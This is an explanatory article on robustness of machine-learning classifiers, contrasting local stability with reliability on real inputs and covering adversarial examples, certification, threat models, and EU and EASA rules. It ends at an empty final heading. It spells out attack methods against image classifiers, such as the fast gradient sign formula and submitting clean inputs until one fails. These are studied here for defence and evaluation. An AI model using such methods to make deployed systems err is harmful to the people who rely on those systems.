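# Local Stability and Reliability on Actual Inputs: What Robustness Requires of Machine Learning Systems

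## The question and the terms it needs

In machine learning, robustness is the ability of a trained system to keep working well when conditions change. Interest in it grew quickly in the 2010s, when neural networks (programs whose behavior comes from numbers adjusted during training on example data) became accurate enough for practical use and then failed in ways that surprised their developers. Researchers still don't agree on a single meaning for the word. Some use it for resistance to small changes in one input, others for steady performance when the whole stream of inputs changes, as when a hospital replaces its X-ray machines. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) measure robustness by the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the output changes, but according to *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (2025), most evaluations equate robustness with ordinary accuracy.

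*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports the best-known failure. The researchers searched for tiny pixel changes that would alter the output of AlexNet, then a leading network for labeling images, on photographs it labeled correctly. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a typical change was about 0.0065, too small for a person to see. In the examples they printed, AlexNet labeled every altered photograph an ostrich.

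Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) found a similar failure in an agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained an agent to play the video game Amidar. It scored well from the usual starting board, but its score fell by an order of magnitude when one line segment was already filled in at the start.

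Is either system robust? Pixel changes of exactly that kind are very unlikely to arise by accident, and normal play never starts from the altered board, so someone who cares only about the inputs a system will receive could dismiss both failures. But if recognizing a photograph includes recognizing a nearly identical one, the failures count strongly against both systems.

### Inputs, errors and distances

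A classifier is a function f that assigns each input x one label from a fixed list. It receives an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The true label of x is c(x). The error set E contains every input for which f(x) and c(x) differ, including inputs that nobody will ever give the classifier.

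Developers estimate how often a classifier errs by running it on data they held back from training. The share of wrong answers is the test error. Users have a slightly different concern, which is how likely the next input is to go wrong. That depends on the operational distribution p, the probabilities with which the system meets its possible inputs in use. (Software engineers call it the operational profile.) Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, define a classifier's unreliability as

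λ = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx

where I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Each error counts in proportion to how often it comes up, and an error that never comes up counts for nothing. Reliability is 1 − λ.

Test error is a good estimate of λ only if the test data resemble the inputs in use and there are enough of them. Zhao and colleagues warn that test data often differ from those inputs, because developers tend to collect balanced numbers of each category, while the categories are not balanced in use. The amount of test data matters most for very reliable systems, since a classifier that errs on average once in 10,000 inputs has about a 37% chance of passing a 10,000-item test without a mistake.

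A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a system's training or test data and those it receives in use. It can change λ without changing f. An agent's operational distribution depends partly on its own policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, because its actions help determine which states come next.

Whether two inputs are nearby depends on a chosen distance d. Common choices are the Euclidean distance and the largest change to any single coordinate. The norm ball of radius ε around x contains every input within distance ε of x. For example, with the largest-change distance and a radius of 8/255, the ball around an image contains every version in which no color value changes by more than 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. A classifier is locally stable at x if it gives the same output for every input in the ball, and locally correct if all those outputs are right.

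An adversarial example, in the most common sense, is an input that a model gets wrong, close to one it gets right. Researchers usually find such inputs by search. Like "robustness", the term has no settled definition. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a broader sense that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it is close to a real one.

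Adversarial accuracy turns these local properties into a score for the whole classifier. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, write it (under the name adversarial robustness) as

P[d(x, E) > ε]

Adversarial accuracy is the probability that an input x from the natural distribution lies farther than ε from the nearest error. It is an average over real inputs, as λ is, so its reputation as a worst-case measure is only partly deserved. Its shortfall from 100% is the integral for λ with I(x) replaced by an indicator that is 1 whenever the ball of radius ε around x contains an error. At ε = 0 the ball contains only x and the integral gives λ again. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) makes the same point for a closely related measure. If reliability and adversarial accuracy use the same distribution, they give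 each real input the same weight, but reliability depends on the output for that input, while adversarial accuracy depends on the worst output in its neighborhood, where almost none of the possible inputs actually occurred.

### Four classifiers on a line

A toy case is enough to prove that reliability and local stability are logically independent. Let each input be a number between 0 and 1, where numbers below 0.5 are cats and the rest are dogs. In use, half the inputs are cats, spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3, and half are dogs, spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9. Let ε be 0.05.

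A threshold classifier outputs "cat" for inputs below 0.5 and "dog" for inputs of 0.5 or more. It makes no errors, and no input in use is within 0.2 of the threshold.

Now suppose the classifier gives the wrong label in four pinholes, which are intervals 0.0001 wide centered on 0.15, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.85. Half the inputs fall in each stretch of length 0.2, a density of 2.5 per unit of length, so λ = 4 × 0.0001 × 2.5 = 0.001, or one mistake in a thousand inputs. But every input in use lies within 0.05 of a pinhole, so the classifier is not locally stable at any of these inputs. If the pinholes shrink to single points, λ falls to exactly zero, but adversarial accuracy remains zero.

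A third classifier outputs "dog" for every input. Zhao and colleagues use it to show why evidence of stability cannot by itself support a claim of reliability, because the classifier is perfectly stable but, on this line, wrong half the time. Adding the same four pinholes, with "cat" as the output inside them, makes it unstable but no more reliable, because the two pinholes where it is now right by luck are offset by the two where it is now wrong.

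| Classifier | Unreliability λ | Inputs where it is locally stable | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Threshold with pinholes | 0.001 | 0% | 0% |
| Always "dog" | 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Always "dog" with pinholes | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

Adversarial accuracy depends on reliability because an input the classifier already gets wrong is at distance zero from an error. The score therefore cannot exceed 1 − λ, which is why the always-"dog" classifier gets 50% despite its perfect stability.

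In spaces with many dimensions, ordinary training produces networks that behave much like a pinhole classifier, though nobody would train one on a line. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, and its test error was 1.54%. They then found, by search, changes averaging 0.065 per pixel that reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero.

The threshold classifier has a perfect row because the gap between cats and dogs is wide. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves more generally that if inputs of different classes are far enough apart compared with the radius of the ball, some classifier is both accurate and locally stable on all of them. Such a gap seems to exist in practice. Zhao and colleagues report that in the image collections studied, images of different classes lie at least 2r apart, with r about 3 to 7 times the radius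 that robustness researchers normally use. On the line, r is 0.2, four times ε. The theorem proves only that such a classifier exists, and training may not find it.

Without a gap, a classifier can be locally correct and locally unstable at the same input. If the inputs are spread evenly over the whole line from 0 to 1, the threshold classifier still makes no errors, but 10% of inputs now lie within 0.05 of the boundary. A perturbation of up to 0.05 can move these inputs across the boundary, which changes both the right answer and the classifier's output. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, traced much confusion in the literature to this point. To decide whether a perturbed input x′ counts as adversarial, some papers compare f(x′) with f(x), the output on the original. Others compare it with c(x), the original's true label, or with c(x′), the true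 label of the perturbed input. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the comparison with c(x′) because only it guarantees that a classifier that is never wrong has no adversarial inputs.

However, the true label c(x′) is usually unknown. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers rarely have labels for perturbed inputs. Most therefore assume that the true label is constant across the ball, as Ford and colleagues do explicitly. This assumption is hard to dispute for invisible changes to photographs. When it holds and the classifier is right at x, local stability and local correctness are equivalent. Being right at x and stable around it is also called astuteness.

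Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that on real-valued inputs no classifier with more than one output can be stable everywhere, however small ε is. On a straight line between two inputs with different labels, the output must switch somewhere, and every ball around the switching point contains both labels. Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, had already noted that only a constant classifier is stable everywhere, but they concluded that stability should be required only around inputs that the data distribution generates. This milder conclusion seems better. In the original example on the line, the threshold classifier is unstable only near 0.5, and no input in use is close to that point. But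 those who favor local guarantees then also need the distribution, to know which balls matter.

### Stability as a counterfactual

If the threshold classifier is given a cat at 0.2, calling it stable implies, among other things, that it would still have output "cat" if the input had been 0.23, even though the input was not 0.23 and may never be. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of the concept of robustness, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) take this to be true of robustness in general. Nobody has to make the change, as long as the system would have stayed stable if somebody had.

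A single counterfactual claim about a classifier is easy to check, because f is a fixed function and anyone with a copy can run it on 0.23. Local stability is difficult to establish because it requires such a claim to be true for every point in the ball, and sampling can miss the points where it is false. In the pinhole classifier, the ball around 0.2 runs from 0.15 to 0.25 and includes half of a pinhole at each end. Together, these halves make up one thousandth of the ball's length, so five hundred random draws from the ball would find no error about 60% of the time.

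Stability claims also don't depend on how likely each scenario is. Freiesleben and Grote contrast robustness with uncertainty estimation, which weights each scenario by its probability. A robustness claim covers every scenario within the agreed range equally, so a single failure refutes it, however improbable that failure is.

Reliability claims have their own condition, since λ describes future performance only while p stays the same. Suppose dogs go from 50% to 95% of the inputs on the line. The unreliability of the always-"dog" classifier falls from 0.5 to 0.05, even though the classifier itself is no better. If inputs to the pinhole classifier began to gather at 0.15, its excellent performance would drop just as sharply.

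### What stays stable, and under which changes

Calling a system robust without further detail is a little like calling a person taller without saying than whom. Freiesleben and Grote argue that a complete claim has four parts: a target, which is the thing that should stay stable; a modifier, which is the thing that changes; a domain, the range of changes under consideration; and a tolerance, the largest acceptable effect on the target. The target T is robust to the modifier M if, for every value m in the domain,

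distance(T, T after setting M to m) ≤ α

where α is the tolerance. "Setting" has a causal sense here. It means intervening to give M the value m, as an experimenter would, and comparing the result with the original T.

Local stability fits this form. The target is the output label, the modifier is the input, the domain is the norm ball, and the tolerance is zero. For a hospital's diagnostic model, the target might be accuracy in use, the modifier the distribution of scans, the domain a list of scanners the hospital might buy, and the tolerance a drop of two percentage points. In the Amidar case, the target is the agent's total score and the modifier is the starting board. A tenfold drop in score exceeds any tolerance a developer would likely set, so the agent fails if the domain includes the board with one segment filled in.

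A network's labels can be robust over one domain but not another. Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise to the digit images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel. The network with the 1.54% test error made no mistakes on the noisy images, but it misclassified every image after the smaller worst-case changes, averaging 0.065, that they had found by search.

The classifier that always answers "dog" perfectly meets the formal definition when the target is its output. Freiesleben and Grote handle such cases by making low error on unseen data from the training distribution a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. They say a model that lacks it has bigger problems than robustness. They also reject unlimited domains, arguing that every model does badly under some distribution of inputs.

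In their account, the user decides how far the domain should reach, and the choice depends on the application. The disagreement over AlexNet and the Amidar agent is then about what the domain should include, and their account leaves it open. People who require local stability include every input in the ball, whether or not it will ever occur, while people who judge a system by its reliability include only the changes they expect in use.

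## The case for requiring stability around each input

Local stability requires a system to handle inputs it may never receive, so the requirement needs justification. Its defenders have given four reasons: an attacker may deliberately supply inputs that cause errors, tests leave too many nearby inputs untried, errors on inputs close to ones the model gets right suggest that it relies on the wrong features, and critical equipment should not react sharply to small changes. Each reason depends on a different premise, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

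### Errors an attacker can find

Ian Goodfellow, a computer scientist then at Google, made the security argument in a signed dissent inside a paper he co-wrote with Gilmer and colleagues. He thought the volume of the input space containing errors was rarely relevant, while his co-authors held that a classifier with a larger volume of errors should be easier to attack. He wrote that errors matter in ordinary use according to how often they come up, and that security also depends on whether an error is easy to find, recurs reliably and appears in many models. An attacker can use one model to work out an input that triggers a shared error, then use that input against another model they cannot inspect.

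His example was the fast gradient sign method, an attack he had helped develop a few years earlier. For each color value in an image, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering it slightly would push the network toward a mistake, then moves every value by the same amount ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the true label, and ∇L lists how fast L rises with each color value. For a given photograph and ε, the formula yields one point, which for a CIFAR-10 picture is one of the 2³⁰⁷² corners of the norm ball. A single point has no volume, so a perturbation drawn uniformly at random from the ball has zero probability of landing on it. Yet most networks without special protection misclassify the image at that point with very high probability.

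Such errors, like the pinholes shrunk to single points, add nothing to λ when inputs are drawn at random from a smoothly spread distribution. An attacker replaces that distribution with one concentrated on the errors, so even a tiny error rate may offer no protection. Gilmer and colleagues describe a high-dimensional synthetic data set on which an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose test error was below one in 100 million.

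The case for requiring stability around each input assumes that somebody wants the system to fail and can submit a precisely chosen input. Goodfellow called it unrealistically optimistic to assume that no attacker is ever present and unrealistically pessimistic to assume that one always is, so the choice of model depends on how common attacks are.

The argument is also weaker as a case for norm balls in particular, because an attacker has no reason to stay inside one. Goodfellow and colleagues, who wrote the 2015 attack paper, had meant small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and they hoped that solutions would carry over to other attacks. As far as Gilmer and colleagues could tell in 2018, the solutions had not. They tested the leading defense for handwritten digits, which had been trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they changed only the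 background and left each digit legible, the defense failed on every image. Security therefore supports requiring stability under whatever changes an attacker can make, and a norm ball contains only some of them.

### Inputs that no test reaches

The norm ball of radius 8/255 around one CIFAR-10 picture contains up to 17³⁰⁷² different pictures, because each of the 3,072 color values has up to 17 possible settings (its own value and eight steps either way). That number has 3,780 digits, so no test can cover more than a negligible share of the pictures.

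Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of work on networks designed to guarantee stability. They object to testing as a measure of robustness because a set of known cases gives no information about perturbations outside that set. This is right for the worst perturbation but too strong for random ones, since a random sample does limit how common failures can plausibly be. A certificate covers every point in the ball around the input, tested or not. In these networks, it comes from a limit on how fast the output scores can change.

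In practice, researchers have repeatedly announced uncertified defenses that withstood the known attacks, and others have then defeated them with a better search. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defenses, across three studies, that proved less robust than their developers had reported. A better search cannot defeat a valid certificate, which guarantees that the ball contains no errors.

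As Jung and Szyller point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), an adversarial accuracy of 90% already allows for failures and does not show how fragile the weakest cases are. A single failure therefore cannot refute such a score, though it would refute a certificate. To expose the most fragile cases, they took training images close to a boundary between classes and relabeled each one as its runner-up class. They then trained a network on the altered set using adversarial training, in which the training inputs are perturbed to fool the network. With 1% of the images mislabeled, a standard attack of up to 8/255 succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images. Perturbations of the same size restored the true label on 91.10% of the mislabeled images that the network had learned.

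The gap is large, but the mislabeled images are unusual. The network had to memorize each false label against the evidence of many similar images, so it is unsurprising that its predictions on them were easy to change. The experiment shows that a network can be fairly stable on average and still be very unstable around some inputs, but it doesn't show how many ordinary inputs are affected.

The aim is to cover untried inputs in general, but one reason to make the guarantee local is that evaluators need to know the correct labels. If the true label is constant across the ball around a labeled photograph, as is usually assumed, that one label applies to a vast number of new inputs. Gilmer and colleagues note that this was the original appeal of the norm ball, and that automated evaluation is difficult in the rest of the input space.

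A certificate can be valid even when the network's answer is wrong, just as the classifier that always answers "dog" is perfectly stable. Brau and colleagues therefore score networks by adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs for which the output is both certified and correct. They must estimate this share from a finite test set, so its value on future inputs remains uncertain. But the networks they review return a certified distance with every output, so an operator can see how far the guarantee extends around each new input.

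A missing certificate is not evidence of instability either. Brau and colleagues explain that a network trained on heavily altered images may be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. Conversely, it is easy to compute an input's exact distance from a linear classifier's boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

The coverage argument doesn't depend on an attacker, but it does assume that untried inputs matter, either because some may occur or because nobody knows which will. Brau and colleagues themselves say that worst-case perturbations rarely occur by chance unless they are large. A critic who trusts the operational distribution can accept everything Brau and colleagues prove about certificates and still doubt that certificates are needed.

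### Errors as a sign of the wrong features

Suppose an invisible change to a photograph of a dog makes a network label it a cat. The ears, tail and fur look the same, so the network must have been relying on something else too. On this argument, the error matters because it is evidence of a problem in the network, whether or not anyone ever submits the altered photograph.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the idea a precise form. For them a feature is any function g that turns an input into a number. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. After centering g so that its average is zero, they call it useful if it is correlated with the label:

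E[y · g(x)] > 0

They call it robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation δ of each input:

E[min y · g(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It helps predict labels on ordinary data, but a small perturbation can make it point to the wrong class. Standard training reinforces any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not it is robust.

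To test whether networks use such features, the researchers picked a new class at random for each CIFAR-10 training picture. They changed each picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to the new class, then gave it that label. To a person, the pictures looked unchanged and nearly all the labels looked wrong. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labeled ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original pictures.

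In a harsher version, all pictures of a class received the same new label, so a network that learned only the visible features would have misclassified nearly every test image. The new network still classified 43.7% correctly, so whatever it had learned from the tiny perturbations must also be present, and predictive, in ordinary photographs.

This would also explain why models share errors, which Goodfellow's security argument depends on. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures relabeled in this way. Attacks computed on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from these pictures. Networks trained separately on similar data probably learn similar fragile features.

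Two studies have replicated the central experiment. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) ran the random version on five collections of medical images and got accuracies well above chance on all five. On tissue slides, for example, the network reached 59%, where guessing would give 11%.

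Later work disputes how much the finding explains. Crawford and colleagues found a second kind of adversarial example, which they call a bug. They attacked one network and checked whether the altered images also affected four others, identical in design but trained from different random starting values. With changes of up to 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks had little effect on the other four networks. With changes of up to 8/255, only 0.2% had so little effect. They also repeated the relabeling experiment with attacks designed not to transfer between networks. Accuracy on normal pictures fell to 11.3% in the random version, barely better than guessing. Such an error is a flaw in one trained network and reveals little about which features that network relies on. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases in 2019, arguing only that fragile features are enough to make a model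 vulnerable.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose superposition as a different mechanism and say that researchers have not reached a consensus on the cause. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap. The overlap does little harm on normal inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many features so that the overlaps add up to a large false signal. In small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units, more superposition made the network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training, using an indirect measure of superposition.

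If this account is right, the features themselves may be sensible, and the fault lies in how the network packs them together. But the two explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links them by arguing that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. On a synthetic data set where the fragile features were known in advance, the network dropped exactly those features.

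Even when fragile features cause the errors, it is debatable whether using them is wrong. Ilyas and colleagues observe that, to a classifier, a tail is no more natural a clue than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. They regard adversarial examples as a human phenomenon because people chose the measure of distance by which the features are fragile. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) similarly argues, on philosophical grounds, that the features may carry real information that people cannot perceive, perhaps because human eyesight is too coarse. If so, an error on a nearby input proves that the model differs from its designers but not that it is defective.

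The results on medical images are a better reason for concern because they link fragile features to failures that occur without an attacker. Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. They tested both kinds of network on clean images and on images degraded by blur, noise, altered contrast and similar damage.

| Images | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on damaged images |
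|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

The adversarially trained networks did worse on clean images in all five collections but better on damaged images in four. The damage was artificial, and the researchers did not try the obvious alternative of training directly on damaged images, which might have closed some of the gap.

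Weaker evidence suggests that fragile features also cause errors on unaltered photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of a standard image network on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. Only the adversarially trained version was right on 4.28% of them, and only the ordinary version was right on 10.00%, so the ordinary version was more accurate overall. When the researchers filtered the fine detail out of the photographs in the 4.28% group, the ordinary version got 31.8% of them right. They conclude that fragile patterns had misled it. But they had selected photographs that this version got wrong, so its accuracy on them started at zero and could not fall. Two networks with different training will also disagree on some images whatever features they use.

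The diagnostic argument is therefore strongest when a system's inputs will change in ways its developers cannot predict. If the inputs will not change, the medical results are a reason to keep the fragile features, which added 2 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on clean images.

### Small changes in critical systems

Engineers of critical equipment have a reason of their own to want stability, which is that no sensor is exact. Two readings of the same scene differ a little, and a component whose output jumps between them is hard to build into anything safe. The mathematical form of the requirement is the condition that gives *Lipschitz Thinking* its name, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz:

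d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′)

The constant L now limits how much the function can amplify a change. If L is 2, an input change of 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.2. Brau and colleagues apply this condition to the scores from which a classifier picks its label, because the label itself has to switch abruptly somewhere and so cannot meet it.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) shows that industry cares about robustness even when no attacker is involved. The paper, by a group that included engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway SNCF, excludes cybersecurity from its scope but still lists robustness among seven main challenges for certifying learned components. It also explains why these components are harder to certify than conventional software. A reviewer can read the instructions that determine a conventional program's behavior,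 but data determine most of a learned component's behavior, so the reviewer has much less basis for predicting what it will do between tested inputs. NASA slides from 2021 list similar concerns at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), including the lack of any guarantee that a component is robust or free of unintended functions.

This argument assumes that the right output also changes gradually, which is often true of a distance or a speed but not of every quantity. A distant aircraft may take up only a few pixels of a camera image, so adding it changes the image only slightly in Euclidean distance, but a collision-avoidance system has to respond to it. The requirement therefore makes sense only for changes that should not matter, such as sensor noise, and engineers have to specify those changes for each application.

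### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Where appropriate, their security measures must also address inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not mention norm balls, distances or proofs, but evidence of local stability is one possible way to support a claim of adequate performance or protection against attacks.

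These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the rules will now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the changes as mainly affecting deadlines and supervision, with the Act's risk-based approach intact.

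The second part of ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, was published in 2023. It explains how to use formal methods, meaning mathematical proof, to check properties such as whether an output stays stable throughout a chosen region of inputs. The standard is voluntary and concerns method, so users decide which regions to check and how large they should be.

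EASA's guidance comes closest to requiring local stability. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them under human oversight. EASA asks applicants to verify that the trained model is stable across its operating domain, meaning that small perturbations of an input barely change the output. It treats performance in adverse conditions as a separate objective, so a good average score in those conditions does not establish that the model is stable.

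The concept paper is guidance, not law. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. It also drafted a third issue of the concept paper and accepted comments on it until August 12, 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency is now working to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation, such as aerodromes.

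## The case for judging a system by the inputs it meets

A wrong output does no harm until the system receives the input that produces it. People who judge systems by their reliability start from this point. They accept that AlexNet would label an altered photograph an ostrich, but they see no reason to care unless somebody is going to submit that photograph. On their view, developers should try to lower λ, the error rate under the operational distribution, or a version of it that also counts how bad each error is:

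expected harm per input = ∫ h(x) I(x) p(x) dx

Here h(x) is the harm of misclassifying x. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which does more harm by hiding an important message than by letting an advertisement through. Designers of these filters already weight the two errors differently.

The choice of measure matters most when a more stable system is also less accurate. In Mouton and colleagues' tests on tissue slides, the adversarially trained network did better on damaged slides but misread about 125 more clean slides per thousand. A laboratory whose slides are all clean would get the extra errors and no benefit. If its scanner blurs some slides, however, those slides are part of its operational distribution and have to count. At the measured accuracies, the adversarially trained network makes fewer errors overall once damaged slides exceed about 37% of the total.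 The laboratory can choose between the networks by finding out how many of its slides are that bad.

If attackers submit hostile inputs to the system, those inputs belong to p as much as blurred slides do. The choice of defense then depends on which inputs attackers actually submit, and how often. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that researchers had mostly been studying an attacker unlike any real one.

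### What attackers are free to do

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want one particular error or any error, and may have a full copy of the model or only be able to submit inputs and see the results. Gilmer and colleagues focused mostly on which inputs the attacker can submit, and they distinguished five levels of freedom in choosing them.

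| Degree of freedom | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody could detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards |
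| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries a certain content | Spam, or software that does damage |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

Several of these attacks were already common. Pirates who stream a pay-per-view match have to get past software that compares their video with the original. Their viewers want to watch for free and will tolerate cropping or a picture re-filmed from a television screen, so the pirates don't need to hide the changes. Spammers build images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Malware authors can rewrite their code in any way that keeps it working, and the more sophisticated ones encrypt it.

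Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product, service or system in which an attacker would have to make undetectable changes to an input. By July 2018 they had found none, though they allowed that a realistic case might still emerge. Subtlety often helps an attacker, since a subtle attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anybody notices. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different input.

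Gilmer and colleagues inferred the same standard rules from well over fifty papers. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, can move it anywhere within a norm ball, and wins if the classifier gets the result wrong. The defender has to build the model first, and the model must withstand every such attack. Most defense papers assumed an attacker like this, but Gilmer and colleagues had found no example of one.

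A norm ball works badly even as a definition of invisible changes. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually takes it a long way from the original by the standard distances. Two pictures at the same distance from an original can also look very different, one almost identical to it and the other obviously spoiled. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that had used the standard rules to secure a real system.

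The order in which attacker and defender move also affects whether attacks can be treated as part of the operational distribution. If attackers choose a method without reference to the defender's model, their inputs follow a distribution that the defender can sample and train on. If they instead work out each input from the current model, the distribution shifts whenever the model changes, and last month's measured error rate is a poor guide to next month's. This limits the reliability view for any attacker who can adapt, whether or not the attacker stays inside a norm ball.

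### Easier ways to cause an error

Researchers often justified work on adversarial defenses with the example of a stop sign that an attacker alters slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues asked whether someone who wanted to cause crashes would choose this method. Making a subtle adversarial sign takes effort and expertise, and the sign may not fool the model in the car. Knocking the sign over or covering it with a bag takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light.

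Self-driving cars have to cope with missing and misleading signs even if nobody attacks them. Signs blow over in the wind, some intersections lack the sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A car that stays safe when a stop sign is missing is also partly protected when its classifier fails to detect one, though less so when the classifier reads the stop sign as a speed limit. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubted the value of a classifier that resists invisible changes but does worse on the unaltered signs that cars pass every day.

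They raised similar doubts about check fraud and traffic cameras. If an altered check fools only the machine, a bank teller who looks at the image will notice the mismatch and reverse the payment, so a criminal may prefer ordinary forgery. If a license plate confuses the camera's software, the photograph goes to a human reviewer, but a spray that overexposes the plate makes it unreadable to the reviewer too.

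These comparisons depend partly on the physical effort an attack takes. When an attacker submits digital files, software can compute a subtle perturbation very easily, but most such attackers have little reason to keep the change small.

In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. If the inputs come from the operational distribution, the classifier gets each one wrong with probability λ, so the first error takes 1/λ attempts on average. Every defense they surveyed had some test error and was therefore open to this attack.

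A defense that raises test error makes it easier to attack a model by submitting clean inputs until it misclassifies one. With clean slides, an attacker would need about nine attempts to cause the first error in the ordinary tissue-slide network and about four in the adversarially trained one. Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven papers whose defenses increased test error, and conclude that those defenses made the models more vulnerable to this attack.

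The same defenses may still have raised adversarial accuracy. A higher score means that an attacker who can compute the worst perturbation, and has one attempt on a random input, succeeds less often. But attackers without that skill succeed more often, and errors also occur more often by chance. Which model is better depends on how often each of these cases arises in use.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow that puts a figure on this, in keeping with Goodfellow's view that developers should weigh how often attackers are present. Suppose attackers supply a share q of the inputs. A model's overall error rate is then

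(1 − q) · (error on ordinary inputs) + q · (error under attack)

One defended model had a lower overall error rate than an undefended one only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs and were of the kind the comparison assumed. Another defended model was not the best choice at any share of attacks. Hostile messages can easily make up more than 7.1% of what a spam filter receives, but spammers do not keep their changes within a norm ball.

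Real attackers can fool a classifier without any expertise. Not Hotdog was a popular phone app that judged whether a photograph contained a hot dog. It was reasonably accurate on ordinary pictures, but Gilmer and colleagues found many Twitter posts from people who had fooled it with objects including a traffic cone, a granola bar and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The researchers also drew a line at a random angle across images of handwritten digits and submitted the images to the leading defended network. The median number of attempts before an error was six.

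The test set attack gets slower as classifiers improve. At an error rate of one in 10,000, an attacker needs 10,000 attempts on average, and a website might ban the account after the first. A well-crafted perturbation may work immediately, on an input the attacker chooses. The argument was therefore most convincing for image classifiers that got several percent of ordinary inputs wrong, as many did in 2018. Crafted inputs are a relatively larger threat to a system that rarely gets ordinary inputs wrong.

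### How many tests a claim needs

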